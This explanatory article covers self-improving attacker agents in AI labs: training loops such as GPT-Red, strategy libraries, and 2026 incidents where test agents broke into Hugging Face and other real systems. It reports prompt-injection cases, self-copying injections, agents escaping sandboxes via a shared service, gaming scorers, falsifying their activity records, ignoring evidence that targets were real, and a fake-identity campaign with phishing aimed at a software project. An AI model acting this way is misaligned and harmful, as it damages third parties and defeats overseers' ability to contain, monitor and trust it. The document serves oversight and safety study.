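# Oversight of self-improving attacker agents inside AI labs

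## What is a self-improving attacker agent?

A self-improving attacker agent is an AI model with tools that attacks another model, a program or a computer network, and uses what it learns from each attempt to improve the next. AI labs build these agents to find weaknesses in their own systems so they can fix them before hostile outsiders find them. Labs often run them in internal deployment, meaning inside the company that built the model, whether or not the public ever gets access. A good attacker could also harm the lab that owns it, so labs try to limit what the agent can access, monitor what it does, and control who sees the attacks it finds.

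### Red teaming and its two targets

The agents automate an older practice, red teaming. WTOP (2026), a Washington news station, traces it to the Cold War, when the US military set up "enemy" teams to challenge its strategies and expose weak points. The idea later spread to network security, where a red team is a group with permission to imitate an attacker against an organisation's systems. The scope of that permission defines which systems and people the team may target and which methods it may use.

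The glossary of the US standards agency NIST (2025) defines AI red teaming as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in AI systems, including unforeseen behaviour. At first, people did most of this by hand. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) gives the example of outside experts testing the image generator DALL·E 2 in early 2022.

Attacker agents go after two kinds of target. One is an AI model, which they attack through text or images that it reads. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get past the restrictions on a model's answers, such as its refusal to help with a crime. A prompt injection consists of instructions hidden in material the model reads, meant to hijack what it does. The user can supply these instructions directly, but labs worry more about the indirect kind as models take on tasks for people. In an indirect injection, an outsider plants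 the instructions in an email, web page or file, and the model comes across them while working for someone else.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a test of the company's browser agent in which an attacker agent placed a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the browser agent read the email, followed its instructions, and sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive.

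The other target is a computer network or a piece of software, and the attack is an intrusion. The agent looks for a flaw, uses it to gain access it should not have, and often moves on to other machines. The target need not include an AI model. The flaw may also be exploitable elsewhere, since other organisations run the same software.

### Agents, harnesses and test environments

A language model by itself only produces text. To act, it needs a harness, the software that feeds it inputs, carries out its tool calls and returns the results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and the harness together. An attacker can therefore improve through training, which changes the model's weights (the internal numbers that determine its behaviour), or through better instructions, tools and notes around the same weights.

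Labs run the agent's actions in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as virtual computers in the cloud that carry out the model's actions while limiting the code it can run and its effects on anything outside. To test intrusion, testers add a cyber range, a simulated network for practising or measuring attacks. NIST's *cyber range* entry describes it as a safe setting for hands-on training, and it also suits AI agents.

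The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built two elaborate ranges that appear in its paper *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. One involves a 32-step attack on a corporate network, and the other a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. By May 2026, a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete both. According to AISI, it completed the corporate network attack in six of ten attempts and the industrial one in three of ten.

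Many of these tests are capture-the-flag security exercises, in which the agent must retrieve a hidden string, the flag, from a target machine. They are easy to score because the grader only has to check whether the agent produced the right string.

Public versions of frontier models usually come with safety classifiers, filters that block dangerous requests or outputs. Testers often switch them off because a failed attack could otherwise mean either that the model lacked the ability or that the filter blocked it. AISI's *Incident Report* says that the filters were disabled to measure maximum capability, and that internet access was allowed for the same reason, since a capable human attacker would also have it. OpenAI (2026) likewise says that some cyber evaluations lower safeguards to measure underlying capability. This is sound as measurement, but it makes the agent most dangerous while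 it is being tested, when the sandbox and the monitoring must prevent harm without the classifier's help. Some of that monitoring is chain-of-thought monitoring, an automatic review of the model's written reasoning and actions for signs of misconduct.

### The loop: attack, score, learn, store

A self-improving attacker gets better by repeating a cycle. For example, suppose a lab gives a chatbot a made-up PIN and tells it never to reveal the number. The chatbot is the defender model, the one the attacker tries to make misbehave. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks of this sort.

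1. *Attack.* The agent writes a message, and the harness delivers it to the chatbot.
2. *Score.* A short program checks whether the PIN appears in the reply.
3. *Learn.* The agent reads the reply and works out why the message failed or succeeded. Alternatively, the lab applies reinforcement learning, training in which behaviour that earns reward becomes more likely.
4. *Store.* The lesson goes somewhere that outlasts the attempt, such as a written note, a piece of code or the model's weights. The next attempt starts from there.

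*Genesis* (2025), a system that attacks web-browsing agents, follows this plan almost exactly. An attacker module writes the injection and a scorer grades its effect. A third module, the strategist, then reads the whole record and summarizes the principle behind the outcome. It saves that principle, as plain language or runnable code, in a strategy library, the store of attack methods that an agent keeps and reuses.

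Intrusions can be scored much more objectively than jailbreaks. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *CyberEvolver* that a single executable check, such as whether a flag matches, determines success at a cyber task. Deciding whether a chatbot's answer was harmful takes judgement, and Wallace and colleagues score it against a rubric. A vaguer score leaves more room for reward hacking, which means earning the reward in a way the designers did not intend.

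The usual measure of an attacker is its attack success rate, the share of test cases in which at least one attack works. Because one success is enough, the rate depends heavily on the number of attempts. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of working, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts works is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, so an attack with a 10% chance works at least once in ten attempts about 65% of the time. An agent can therefore look better simply because it made more attempts.

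Fan and colleagues separated the effect of learning from the effect of repeated tries. They ran an unchanged agent up to 16 times on each hacking task, and going from 4 tries to 16 raised its success rate by only 1.4 percentage points on average. Then they gave the agent a similar number of tries but let it diagnose its failures and revise its own harness in between. Across four models and several sets of tasks, the revised agents beat the 16-try result by 13.6 points on average, with no change to any model's weights. So learning accounts for most of the gain, at least on tasks like these, where repetition alone had almost stopped helping.

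### How open-ended is the loop?

An open-ended loop has no fixed list of methods and no fixed end point. Few systems fit that description completely, so it is more useful to ask what a given loop may change. *Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) similarly sorts automated red-teaming methods by what they keep for reuse.

- **The attack.** The agent rewrites its message or payload, within a strategy that a person designed.
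- **The library.** The agent also accumulates methods. *RedEvoAgent* (2026) maintains a skill document with attack strategies and a record of which tools to try first.
- **The weights.** Training changes the model itself. OpenAI trained its Atlas attacker this way, and later GPT-Red, which learned by self-play: attacker and defenders train against each other, so that each makes the other's task harder.
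- **The agent's own workflow.** Gautam and Bahramali (2026), in *AutoRISE*, have a coding agent edit whole attack programs, including the order in which they do things. In *AgenticRed* (2026) a separate model redesigns the entire red-teaming system over several generations. Within four of them it produced a system with a 98% attack success rate against Llama-3-8B, a small open model, though the method struggled when DeepSeek-R1 did the designing.
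- **The targets.** *OpenART* (2026) changes the test environment from round to round, so the agent under attack faces new situations as well as new messages.

A loop can do several of these at once. Each further item on the list makes it harder for a supervisor to predict what the agent will try. A supervisor can read a list of twenty approved methods, but can't review methods that a rewritten program has yet to invent. The list is not strictly a ranking of danger, however, because an agent that only rewrites messages can do real damage if it has an open internet connection.

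The published systems keep some things fixed. CyberEvolver may devise new methods but gets at most 16 attempts at a target under its default settings. Mao and colleagues' loop ends when it exhausts its budget or a monitor writes a stop signal. Researchers guard the scorer most consistently. *AutoRISE* uses a fixed one, *OpenART* holds both the objective and the evaluator constant, and Mao and colleagues place the evaluation system outside the attacker's control. If an agent could edit its own scorer, that would be an easier way to get a high score than attacking a target.

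### Why labs want such agents

The case for self-improving attacker agents starts with the limits of human testers. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) says that human red-teaming exercises find valuable attacks but take a lot of time to design and run, and cannot supply the volume and variety that training needs.

Labs harden a model through adversarial training, which rewards the model for resisting attacks. Wallace and colleagues argue that a model trained on a small collection of attacks quickly overfits, learning to resist the particular patterns in that collection but staying vulnerable to anyone who adapts. A defender therefore needs many different attacks, and new ones as it gets better at stopping the old ones.

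OpenAI reported in 2024 that earlier automated attackers tended either to repeat known strategies or to come up with novel ones that did not work. An attacker that learns from feedback can avoid both problems, because its reward favours what works against the current defender and can also favour novelty. OpenAI reports that its attacker for the Atlas browser agent found strategies that had appeared neither in its human red-teaming campaign nor in outside reports. The company then trained a new version of the agent against the attacks and shipped it to all Atlas users.

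The findings can also guide repairs outside training. Mao and colleagues had their agent record the condition that made each attack possible, then patched those conditions. Attack success on one benchmark fell by 41 percentage points, a larger drop than the best general-purpose defence achieved.

These results come from the people who built the attackers. OpenAI thinks prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved". Wallace and colleagues add that humans may still find kinds of attack that their agent misses, which is a reason to keep human red teams as well.

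The defensive case for intrusion agents depends more on measurement. OpenAI runs its cybersecurity evaluations to learn what its models can do and which safeguards they need before deployment. The agents also have a direct benefit, because the software's owner can fix a confirmed flaw. Fan and colleagues count this among the attractions of the field because every solved case has value on its own, for example as proof for a bug bounty, the payment a company makes to people who report flaws. An attacker could use the same proof to break in, so security people call such knowledge dual-use, meaning useful for both defence and attack.

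### Four risks

The most immediate danger is scope creep, in which an agent acts beyond its authorised scope. A persistent agent with a hard task will look for ways to complete it that its operators did not anticipate. In July 2026, AISI found that agents had acted outside the limits of a test in 10 of 122 runs.

An agent can step outside its scope without harming real systems, although the two often happen together, as when OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face that same month. An agent can also do harm while apparently believing it is still within scope. In one test that OpenAI describes, a model attacked a real website because the made-up target happened to have the same name and the test environment was wrongly connected to the internet.

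Leaked attack knowledge is a risk even if the agent never misbehaves. A strategy library exists to make attacks reusable, and *RedEvoAgent*'s skill document also works when a different attacker model uses it, which helps a research team but would help a thief just as much. OpenAI warned in 2024 that red teaming creates information hazards, because exposing a little-known technique can speed up misuse.

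Finally, labs can make wrong release decisions if they misread the agent's results. A test can understate the danger. AISI found that a later version of the same model, with no new release, noticeably changed AISI's estimate of what frontier models could do. Reward hacking can instead inflate a score, so that a model appears to have a skill when it only found the answer. A loop's own score may also poorly predict how well its attacks work elsewhere. When Mao and colleagues removed the component that audits their agent's findings, success during the search fell only from 74.0% to 72.5%, but success on cases the agent had not seen fell by almost 18 points.

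## How does an attacker agent improve itself?

The best-documented case of an attacker agent that improves through training is GPT-Red, which OpenAI presented in July 2026. Wallace and colleagues started from GPT-5.5, the company's best model at the time, and trained it to attack other GPT models. The run used roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for a recent production model, making it the largest safety training run documented by any lab. GPT-Red specialises in prompt injection, with some training on jailbreaks, but its training environments do not cover network intrusion.

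### One round of training

In each round, GPT-Red attacks a defender model drawn from a varied group. For example, the defender might be an assistant that answers questions using a person's calendar.

1. *Environment.* The training program picks a task, the files that go with it and a defender. OpenAI made most of these environments by converting tasks it already used to teach its models ordinary skills.
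2. *Place and goal.* The program chooses where the attack will go, such as the description of one calendar event. It also gives GPT-Red a goal, such as getting the defender to send simulated private data to an outsider. GPT-Red usually sees the user's latest message and the original text of the event.
3. *Trial.* GPT-Red drafts an attack and tries it on the defender through a special tool. The tool returns what the defender did, along with other feedback such as comments from a judge model. GPT-Red can revise and try again until it is satisfied or runs out of time. The trials do not count towards its score.
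4. *Validity check.* Programs and language models check whether the final attack obeys the rules. An invalid attack earns zero.
5. *Reward.* The harness inserts the attack and the defender carries on with its task. GPT-Red earns reward if the defender does what the goal describes. The defender earns reward for resisting and for finishing the user's task, so it gains little by refusing to do anything.
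6. *Update.* Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights of both models, and a new round begins.

The trial stage makes a large difference even without training. Wallace and colleagues gave an unchanged model a fixed number of queries to a defender. The model succeeded more often when it could revise one attack in response to feedback than when it made separate attempts, and the gap grew with the number of queries. OpenAI had already given its Atlas attacker a similar simulator in 2025. That attacker could also read the defender's private reasoning, an advantage outsiders lack.

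GPT-Red's success rate goes up and down during training because the attacker and the defenders are both learning. It rises when the attacker finds a new strategy and falls as the defenders learn to resist it. Simple attacks appear early, and more elaborate ones emerge later. The attacker does not seem to forget old skills, since its later versions beat nearly every version of the defender more often than its earlier versions did.

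The variety of defenders matters too. In early experiments with only one defender, attackers often settled on a narrow class of attack. When the defender did not learn, the attacker became good mainly at beating that defender and did worse against others. Wallace and colleagues then trained an attacker against nine fixed defenders and replayed its successful attacks on the models they were not written for. Many failed, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each opponent's particular weaknesses.

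### The limits people set

People decide in advance what GPT-Red may change. It can change either a single tool response (what a model gets back from using a tool, such as one search result) or a small set of unimportant files. It cannot change the search tool itself or the file where a user keeps standing instructions for the agent. Some environments also limit the attack's length or require it to match the format of the text it replaces. For jailbreaks, a filter rejects any attack that already contains the forbidden content and only asks for it in another form, because a success would give the user nothing new.

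These rules keep the attacks realistic and make reward hacking harder. An attacker that could rewrite the user's request would win easily and teach the defender nothing about outside threats. The harness enforces the placement rule by inserting the attack into the chosen slot itself. The content rules depend on the automatic checkers, which can make mistakes. Wallace and colleagues judged their checks highly effective after inspecting examples, but they give no error rate. They also describe a common trick in which attackers earned reward without exposing a real weakness, by exploiting ambiguous task wording so that the grader marked a harmless reply as a violation.

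OpenAI also wants GPT-Red to follow whatever limits a new test sets. Giving invalid attacks zero reward encourages this, and the company mixed in some of its standard training to keep the model honest and following instructions. Wallace and colleagues found the trained model easy to steer with examples and general guidance. They don't report testing whether it obeys limits that software doesn't enforce, which a supervisor would most want to know before giving it access to real systems.

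### How strong is the trained attacker?

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human red-teamers by recreating scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the humans.

Only part of that gap comes from attack training. GPT-5.5 roughly matched the humans when it had to write a single attack without testing it, and did much better when it could query the defender. GPT-Red improved on that result.

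Another test shows more clearly what the training added, because it gave GPT-Red and an unchanged GPT-5.5 the same harness. Each attacked a coding agent on ten tasks that involved stealing data, and could carry lessons from one task to the next and choose what to attack. They made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red solved harder ones. The experiment was small, with three runs per attacker.

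### The vending-machine test

OpenAI also tested GPT-Red on Vendy, an AI agent built by Andon Labs that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. Vendy talks to customers over Slack, tracks stock, changes prices and orders products. GPT-Red received a description of Vendy, access to a simulation that closely mirrored it, and three objectives: cut the price of an expensive item to the 50-cent minimum, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. GPT-Red refined its attacks in the simulation, then used them on the live agent and achieved all three objectives.

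Red teaming requires permission from whoever is responsible for the system. Several facts suggest that this was an authorised, controlled test. The machine was in OpenAI's own office, the objectives were specific, the possible losses were small, and the trial and error took place in simulation. OpenAI later disclosed the flaws and reported that new safeguards were being tested.

None of those facts amounts to permission, however. Consent seems likely given the setting, but Wallace and colleagues do not say whether Andon Labs agreed beforehand, or whether the customer with the cancelled order was a real person who knew about the test. The disclosure came after the attack, so it cannot count as consent. GPT-Red had a target, a goal and a way to send messages, and would have acted much the same with or without permission, so the people running the test had to make sure that it was authorised.

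### Agents that keep a strategy library

Few organisations can afford training on this scale. Academic researchers more often leave the model's weights unchanged and build up a library of strategies for it to use.

*AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) fills its attack library from the research literature. Its agent searches for recent papers on attacking language models, scores them for novelty and promise, and turns the best ideas into code. It also combines ideas from several papers into new attacks. The system tests each attack on a sample of harmful requests, and the agent revises the code if the attack succeeds on fewer than 30% of them. The system also records how often each attack worked, alone and in combination with others, and how many queries it needed. It uses these records to choose an attack for each new case.

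Zhou and colleagues report that AutoRedTeamer achieved 20% higher attack success than existing methods against Llama-3.1-70B, an open model, with 46% less computation. Against GPT-4o, however, it succeeded 69% of the time, compared with 76% for AutoDAN-Turbo, an earlier system that collects attack strategies. These results compare whole systems, so they do not show how much the stored attacks and records contributed.

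*Genesis*, a system that attacks web-browsing agents, keeps a library of strategies, each stored with the task it came from and a score for how well it worked. For a new task, the attacker retrieves the ten most relevant entries, randomly alters the weak ones and combines the strong ones.

*SIR* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that learns mainly from failure. Its targets are agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. The attacker starts with a library of 11 principles that the researchers wrote in plain language. When an attack fails, a language model analyzes what stopped it and adds a new principle to the library for use in every later task. A refusal can help the attacker because it often reveals what gave the attack away. These lessons raised the success rate from 10% to 24% against Claude Opus 4.8 and from 8% to 28% against Gemini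 3.5 Flash, with ten attempts per case both with and without them. An attack counted as a success only if the target agent also completed the user's original task, so the user might not have noticed anything wrong.

Both teams also tested whether lessons from one set of tasks helped on new ones.

| System and target | Success without earlier lessons | Success with earlier lessons |
|---|---|---|
| *Genesis*, web agent using GPT-4o | 44.5% | 53.0% |
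| *Genesis*, web agent using GPT-5 | 19.3% | 24.0% |
| Xiong and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 | 28% | 48% |
| Xiong and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 | 12% | 20% |
| Xiong and colleagues, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6% | 26% |

The *Genesis* rows understate the value of a library, because the version without earlier lessons still builds one as it works through the new tasks. Removing both the library and the module that writes its entries cut success against the GPT-4o agent to 29.9%. Plain-language entries helped more than code, with a text-only library reaching 48.8% and a code-only library 32.4%.

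Lessons also carry over between models. A *Genesis* library built with GPT-5 worked slightly better for GPT-4o than the library GPT-4o had built for itself. Xiong and colleagues took two principles learned against Claude Opus 4.6 and tried each against Gemini 3.5 Flash. One raised the success rate from 8% to 18%, and the other raised it to 12%. The experiment had only 50 cases, so the smaller gain is two extra successes. Still, the results suggest that much of what these agents learn is general knowledge about how to attack, so a lab has to protect the library as well as the model.

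### Redesigning the whole attack system

*AgenticRed* gives the loop more freedom by letting a model rewrite the attack procedure. In each generation, GPT-5 writes several complete attack programs. The system tests them on a small sample of harmful requests and adds the best to an archive, which GPT-5 uses when it writes the next generation. The system also stores individual prompts. The failed prompts help later programs avoid repeating mistakes, and new attacks can be compared with the successful ones to judge whether they are really different.

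The resulting programs, evolved against small open models, also worked on commercial ones without adjustment. They succeeded on every request in the benchmark against GPT-5.1 and on 60% against Claude Sonnet 3.5. These scores may be slightly inflated, because in a sample of 200 replies, human raters disagreed with about 9% of the successes the automatic judge had counted.

This loop is much less independent than it looks. Its archive began with two attack systems that the researchers had prepared, and when they removed the stronger one, the search stopped improving after the second generation. GPT-5 also kept reusing ideas from published research. In one run of ten generations, two familiar types of technique each appeared ten times. At least with the models in this study, an agent that is free to redesign everything can still produce variations on known methods. This is somewhat reassuring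 for supervisors, but it may not last as the models that write the programs improve.

### Does the safety flywheel turn?

Wallace and colleagues believe that GPT-Red has started a "flywheel" for safety, in which a stronger attacker makes the next GPT model more robust, and that model then helps train a stronger attacker.

After OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts succeeded against it in the competition scenarios. On one hard class of direct injection, the share of attacks resisted rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6. After correction for one grading error, the results also showed that GPT-5.6 resisted all the human-written attacks from the competition. OpenAI found no loss of general ability.

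GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 differ in many ways besides GPT-Red, so the comparison cannot show how much of the improvement the attacker caused. In a smaller experiment, Wallace and colleagues trained defenders against a fixed attacker, a fixed attacker that could query the defender, and an attacker that learned through self-play. Self-play produced the fastest improvement and the most robust defender.

The figure of under 4% is an average over attempts, while the earlier 84% was the share of scenarios in which GPT-Red found a working attack, so the two are not directly comparable. If each attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, an attacker would have about even odds of succeeding at least once in 17 tries. Real attempts are not independent, and some scenarios may resist them all. OpenAI also tested the model without the protections that surround it in a finished product, and those protections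 should make real attacks harder.

GPT-5.6 did less well on unfamiliar material. OpenAI trained it on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. It also kept some datasets and all coding tasks out of training for further tests. GPT-5.6 ended up resisting more than 50% of the attacks in every test and 89% in the best one. Five of the six benchmarks for direct injection consist of attacks that GPT-Red generated. The results on those five show that GPT-5.6 can resist this family of attackers, but they are weaker evidence that it can resist a person or a rival system that attacks differently.

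Later figures suggest that indirect injection remains harder to defend against than direct attacks. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks in the company's October tests. The model resisted 97.13% of indirect attacks, so about one in 35 got through.

There is less evidence that the stronger defender will produce a stronger attacker. GPT-Red trained against models up to GPT-5.5, so its low success against GPT-5.6 is little evidence of how well a successor will do if it trains against GPT-5.6 from the start. Wallace and colleagues expect that successor to learn more from the tougher opponent. *AgenticRed* gives a reason to doubt this, because an attacker that almost never succeeds earns too little reward to learn from. However, OpenAI noted in 2025 that its attackers become more capable whenever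 their underlying models improve, and that would continue even if the attack training stalled.

The published tests also leave out much of what a supervisor needs to know about the attacker's growing ability. They use GPT-Red mainly against OpenAI's own models, so they do not show how dangerous it would be to other companies' products. They also do not measure whether learning to deceive AI models makes GPT-Red better at related tasks, such as breaking into networks or getting past the monitors that watch it. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from its products so that outsiders cannot use its skills, but the company cannot learn from that separation how strong those skills have become.

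A disclosure in September 2026 shows that an attacker agent can learn abilities that its earlier success rates did not measure. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, reports that GPT-Red had found injections that copy themselves from one message or file to the next, much like a computer worm. OpenAI saw no effects outside its simulations. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a Chinese trade press article, dates the discovery to June, during the adversarial training of GPT-5.6, after researchers had added self-copying to the attacker's goals. Smaller models were enough for some of the attacks, and GPT-5.5 found another without GPT-Red's special training. OpenAI now plans to train future models against such injections, which may improve the defence.

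## What happened when attacker agents reached real systems?

Within two weeks in 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that AI agents had attacked real targets during cybersecurity tests. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Anthropic reported on 30 July that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. On 4 August AISI disclosed that agents in one of its tests had targeted software developers and a public software project.

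In all of these cases, testers were evaluating models on hacking exercises with the safety classifiers off, not deploying self-improving attackers. Some parts of a self-improvement loop were still present, especially in the OpenAI case, because of what had happened while the company was training the model that led the attack.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. In each task, the agent must exploit a particular vulnerability in a program and retrieve a flag as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone in a sandbox with no direct internet access. But the sandboxes shared one service that could reach the internet, Artifactory, which OpenAI hosted so that agents could install software packages.

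Two models took part in the attack, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork, among other things. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that the research model ran about 95% of the agents.

On 8 July agents began leaving messages for one another in Artifactory, and some got onto the internet by exploiting flaws in the service. Two days later an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online and posted them for the others. On 11 July agents uploaded malicious datasets that made Hugging Face's servers reveal secrets and then run the agents' commands. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents went from the first compromised server process to administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

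Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, which exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Some agents acted as coordinators and handed out assignments. A few refused to help, and OpenAI quotes one that called the break-in "clearly unethical". But more than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began quickly joined in.

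The agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for Hugging Face. They took full control of at least one machine, downloaded four private code repositories, and collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging. They also edited a private code repository, though the change never reached the live product.

Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions the agents took between 9 and 13 July. According to the company's summary, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, which all seemed to be connected with ExploitGym or a related benchmark called CyberGym. The agents also read some records of search queries. Hugging Face found no effect on other customers' models or datasets. Dubach warns in *The OpenAI–Hugging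 Face Incident in Plain English* that a lack of bulk copying in the logs does not prove that no data left the company.

The reconstruction also corrected OpenAI's initial statement that its models obtained test solutions from Hugging Face's production database. According to SOC Prime's *Hugging Face Breach*, network restrictions kept the agents out of the main production database, but the agents reached a separate internal database that held the five datasets.

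Hugging Face lost little customer data, but the cleanup was still extensive. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists rebuilt servers, replaced credentials, outside forensic specialists and a report to law enforcement. The company also advised users to replace their access tokens.

The attack also affected other organisations. The agents launched it from a program that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had put online. OpenAI (2026) counted four accounts on four outside services that the agents had entered during the incident. The agents used one account as a relay and another for storage. They also attacked OpenAI, and by 19 July they had administrator access to one of its research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

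#### Who worked out what had happened?

Hugging Face detected the intrusion first, with a system that uses language models to pick real threats out of its security data. When it disclosed the attack on 16 July, it knew that the attacker was an autonomous agent system, but not who it belonged to. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

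An OpenAI security alert on 19 July led staff to files that the agents had stored on an outside service. The files contained Hugging Face credentials, so OpenAI asked the company to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in response to the break-in, and this was how OpenAI discovered that it was the attacker. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this the best detail in the story.

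Hugging Face complained that the safeguards on commercial frontier models had hindered its investigation. When its staff submitted the attack logs for analysis, the providers' filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish investigators from attackers. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, which they could run on their own machines. The company noted at the time that usage policies restricted its investigators but not the attacker. It did not yet know that OpenAI had switched off the classifiers for its test.

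OpenAI's first statement left a lot unexplained, and Fortune (2026) reported that executives at other AI companies were pressing it for more information. On 26 August OpenAI published its technical report, which describes the models' behaviour as misaligned. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". According to the report, the shared package service undermined the isolation between agents and gave them a route to the internet, OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors were not running on these evaluations, and staff had failed to act on several earlier warning signs.

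#### The independent investigation

Wijk and colleagues published their findings the same day. Two work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and had access to about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning.

Wijk and colleagues mainly correct earlier accounts of what the agents were trying to get from Hugging Face. Hugging Face, which saw the agents only from outside, had inferred that they were trying to steal the test solutions, and OpenAI had at first said much the same. The transcripts suggest that the agents were mostly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Wijk and colleagues are more likely to be right because they could read the agents' reasoning, although both accounts describe cheating.

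The three researchers describe the limits of their investigation. OpenAI chose the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove any non-public information from their report. The researchers say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. Their remit excluded the training that produced the behaviour, OpenAI's safeguards, and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. They could not run the research model themselves.

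The researchers also had far too much text to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. They say they cannot rule out that it misled them. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified parts of their own activity records, although the cases the researchers found were small and obvious tests. The message count is fairly reliable because it comes from a copy of the board. Claims about what hundreds of agents were thinking depend much more on an AI model's summaries.

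### Claude models and three organisations

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Claude broke into real systems in six of them. These made up three incidents, because Claude attacked the same company in four of the runs.

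All of the incidents involving Claude took place in test environments built by Irregular, a firm that runs security evaluations for AI labs. Claude had to find a flag in a made-up network. The instructions said that the network was a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic had left the connection open. Claude could therefore reach the internet without breaking out of the test environment, as OpenAI's agents had to do.

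- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs the model recognised that the company was real, and it carried on each time.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for code in the Python language. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware. Claude obtained that company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems.
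- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 targets when it could not reach the fictional one, and broke into one company's application. It later concluded that the target was real and stopped.

Anthropic started its review and suspended all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, then told the affected organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach had not noticed anything. PyPI's automatic security system had removed the malicious package, but apparently nobody had connected it with an AI test. Claude's earliest break-in was in April, well before OpenAI's agents attacked real companies, and it went undetected for about three months.

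Basic controls failed here. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Nobody had checked that the environment was sealed, the instructions did not say which systems were off limits, and there was no monitor to stop a run in real time.

#### How Anthropic's account changed

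In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In its view, Claude attacked real systems because it had been misinformed and believed they were part of the exercise. The company was also somewhat encouraged that its most recent model had stopped on its own.

Anthropic withdrew much of this in a later assessment. It now thinks Claude's reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real, and that the models were reckless. The company says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run and made it clearer that the environment was real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. They also replayed the run in which the research model had stopped. It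 continued in most replays, so stopping may have been luck.

The damage also looks worse in the later assessment. Anthropic now says that Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. It also found a fourth incident, from January 2026, which it had missed in its first search. In that incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it tried to abandon its task and could not.

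That brings the total to four incidents and seven runs. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to cybersecurity. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the company found nothing else as serious. This suggests that such break-ins are rare, though the result depends on Claude recognising misconduct by other versions of Claude. Anthropic found that some of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

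### The UK AI Security Institute's test

To compare a new cyber range with an existing one, AISI ran seven models on them, for a total of 122 runs. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations.

Most of these actions were part of one long attempt by an agent running on Mythos 5 to get malicious code into a public software project. The agent looked up the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered returning under a new name. It also contacted people directly, and The Record describes phishing emails to real developers.

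The maintainer rejected the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI says that some of the agents' actions had a limited effect in contained circumstances, but it has found no real-world harm. It does not find this very reassuring, because in several cases only an alert human prevented harm.

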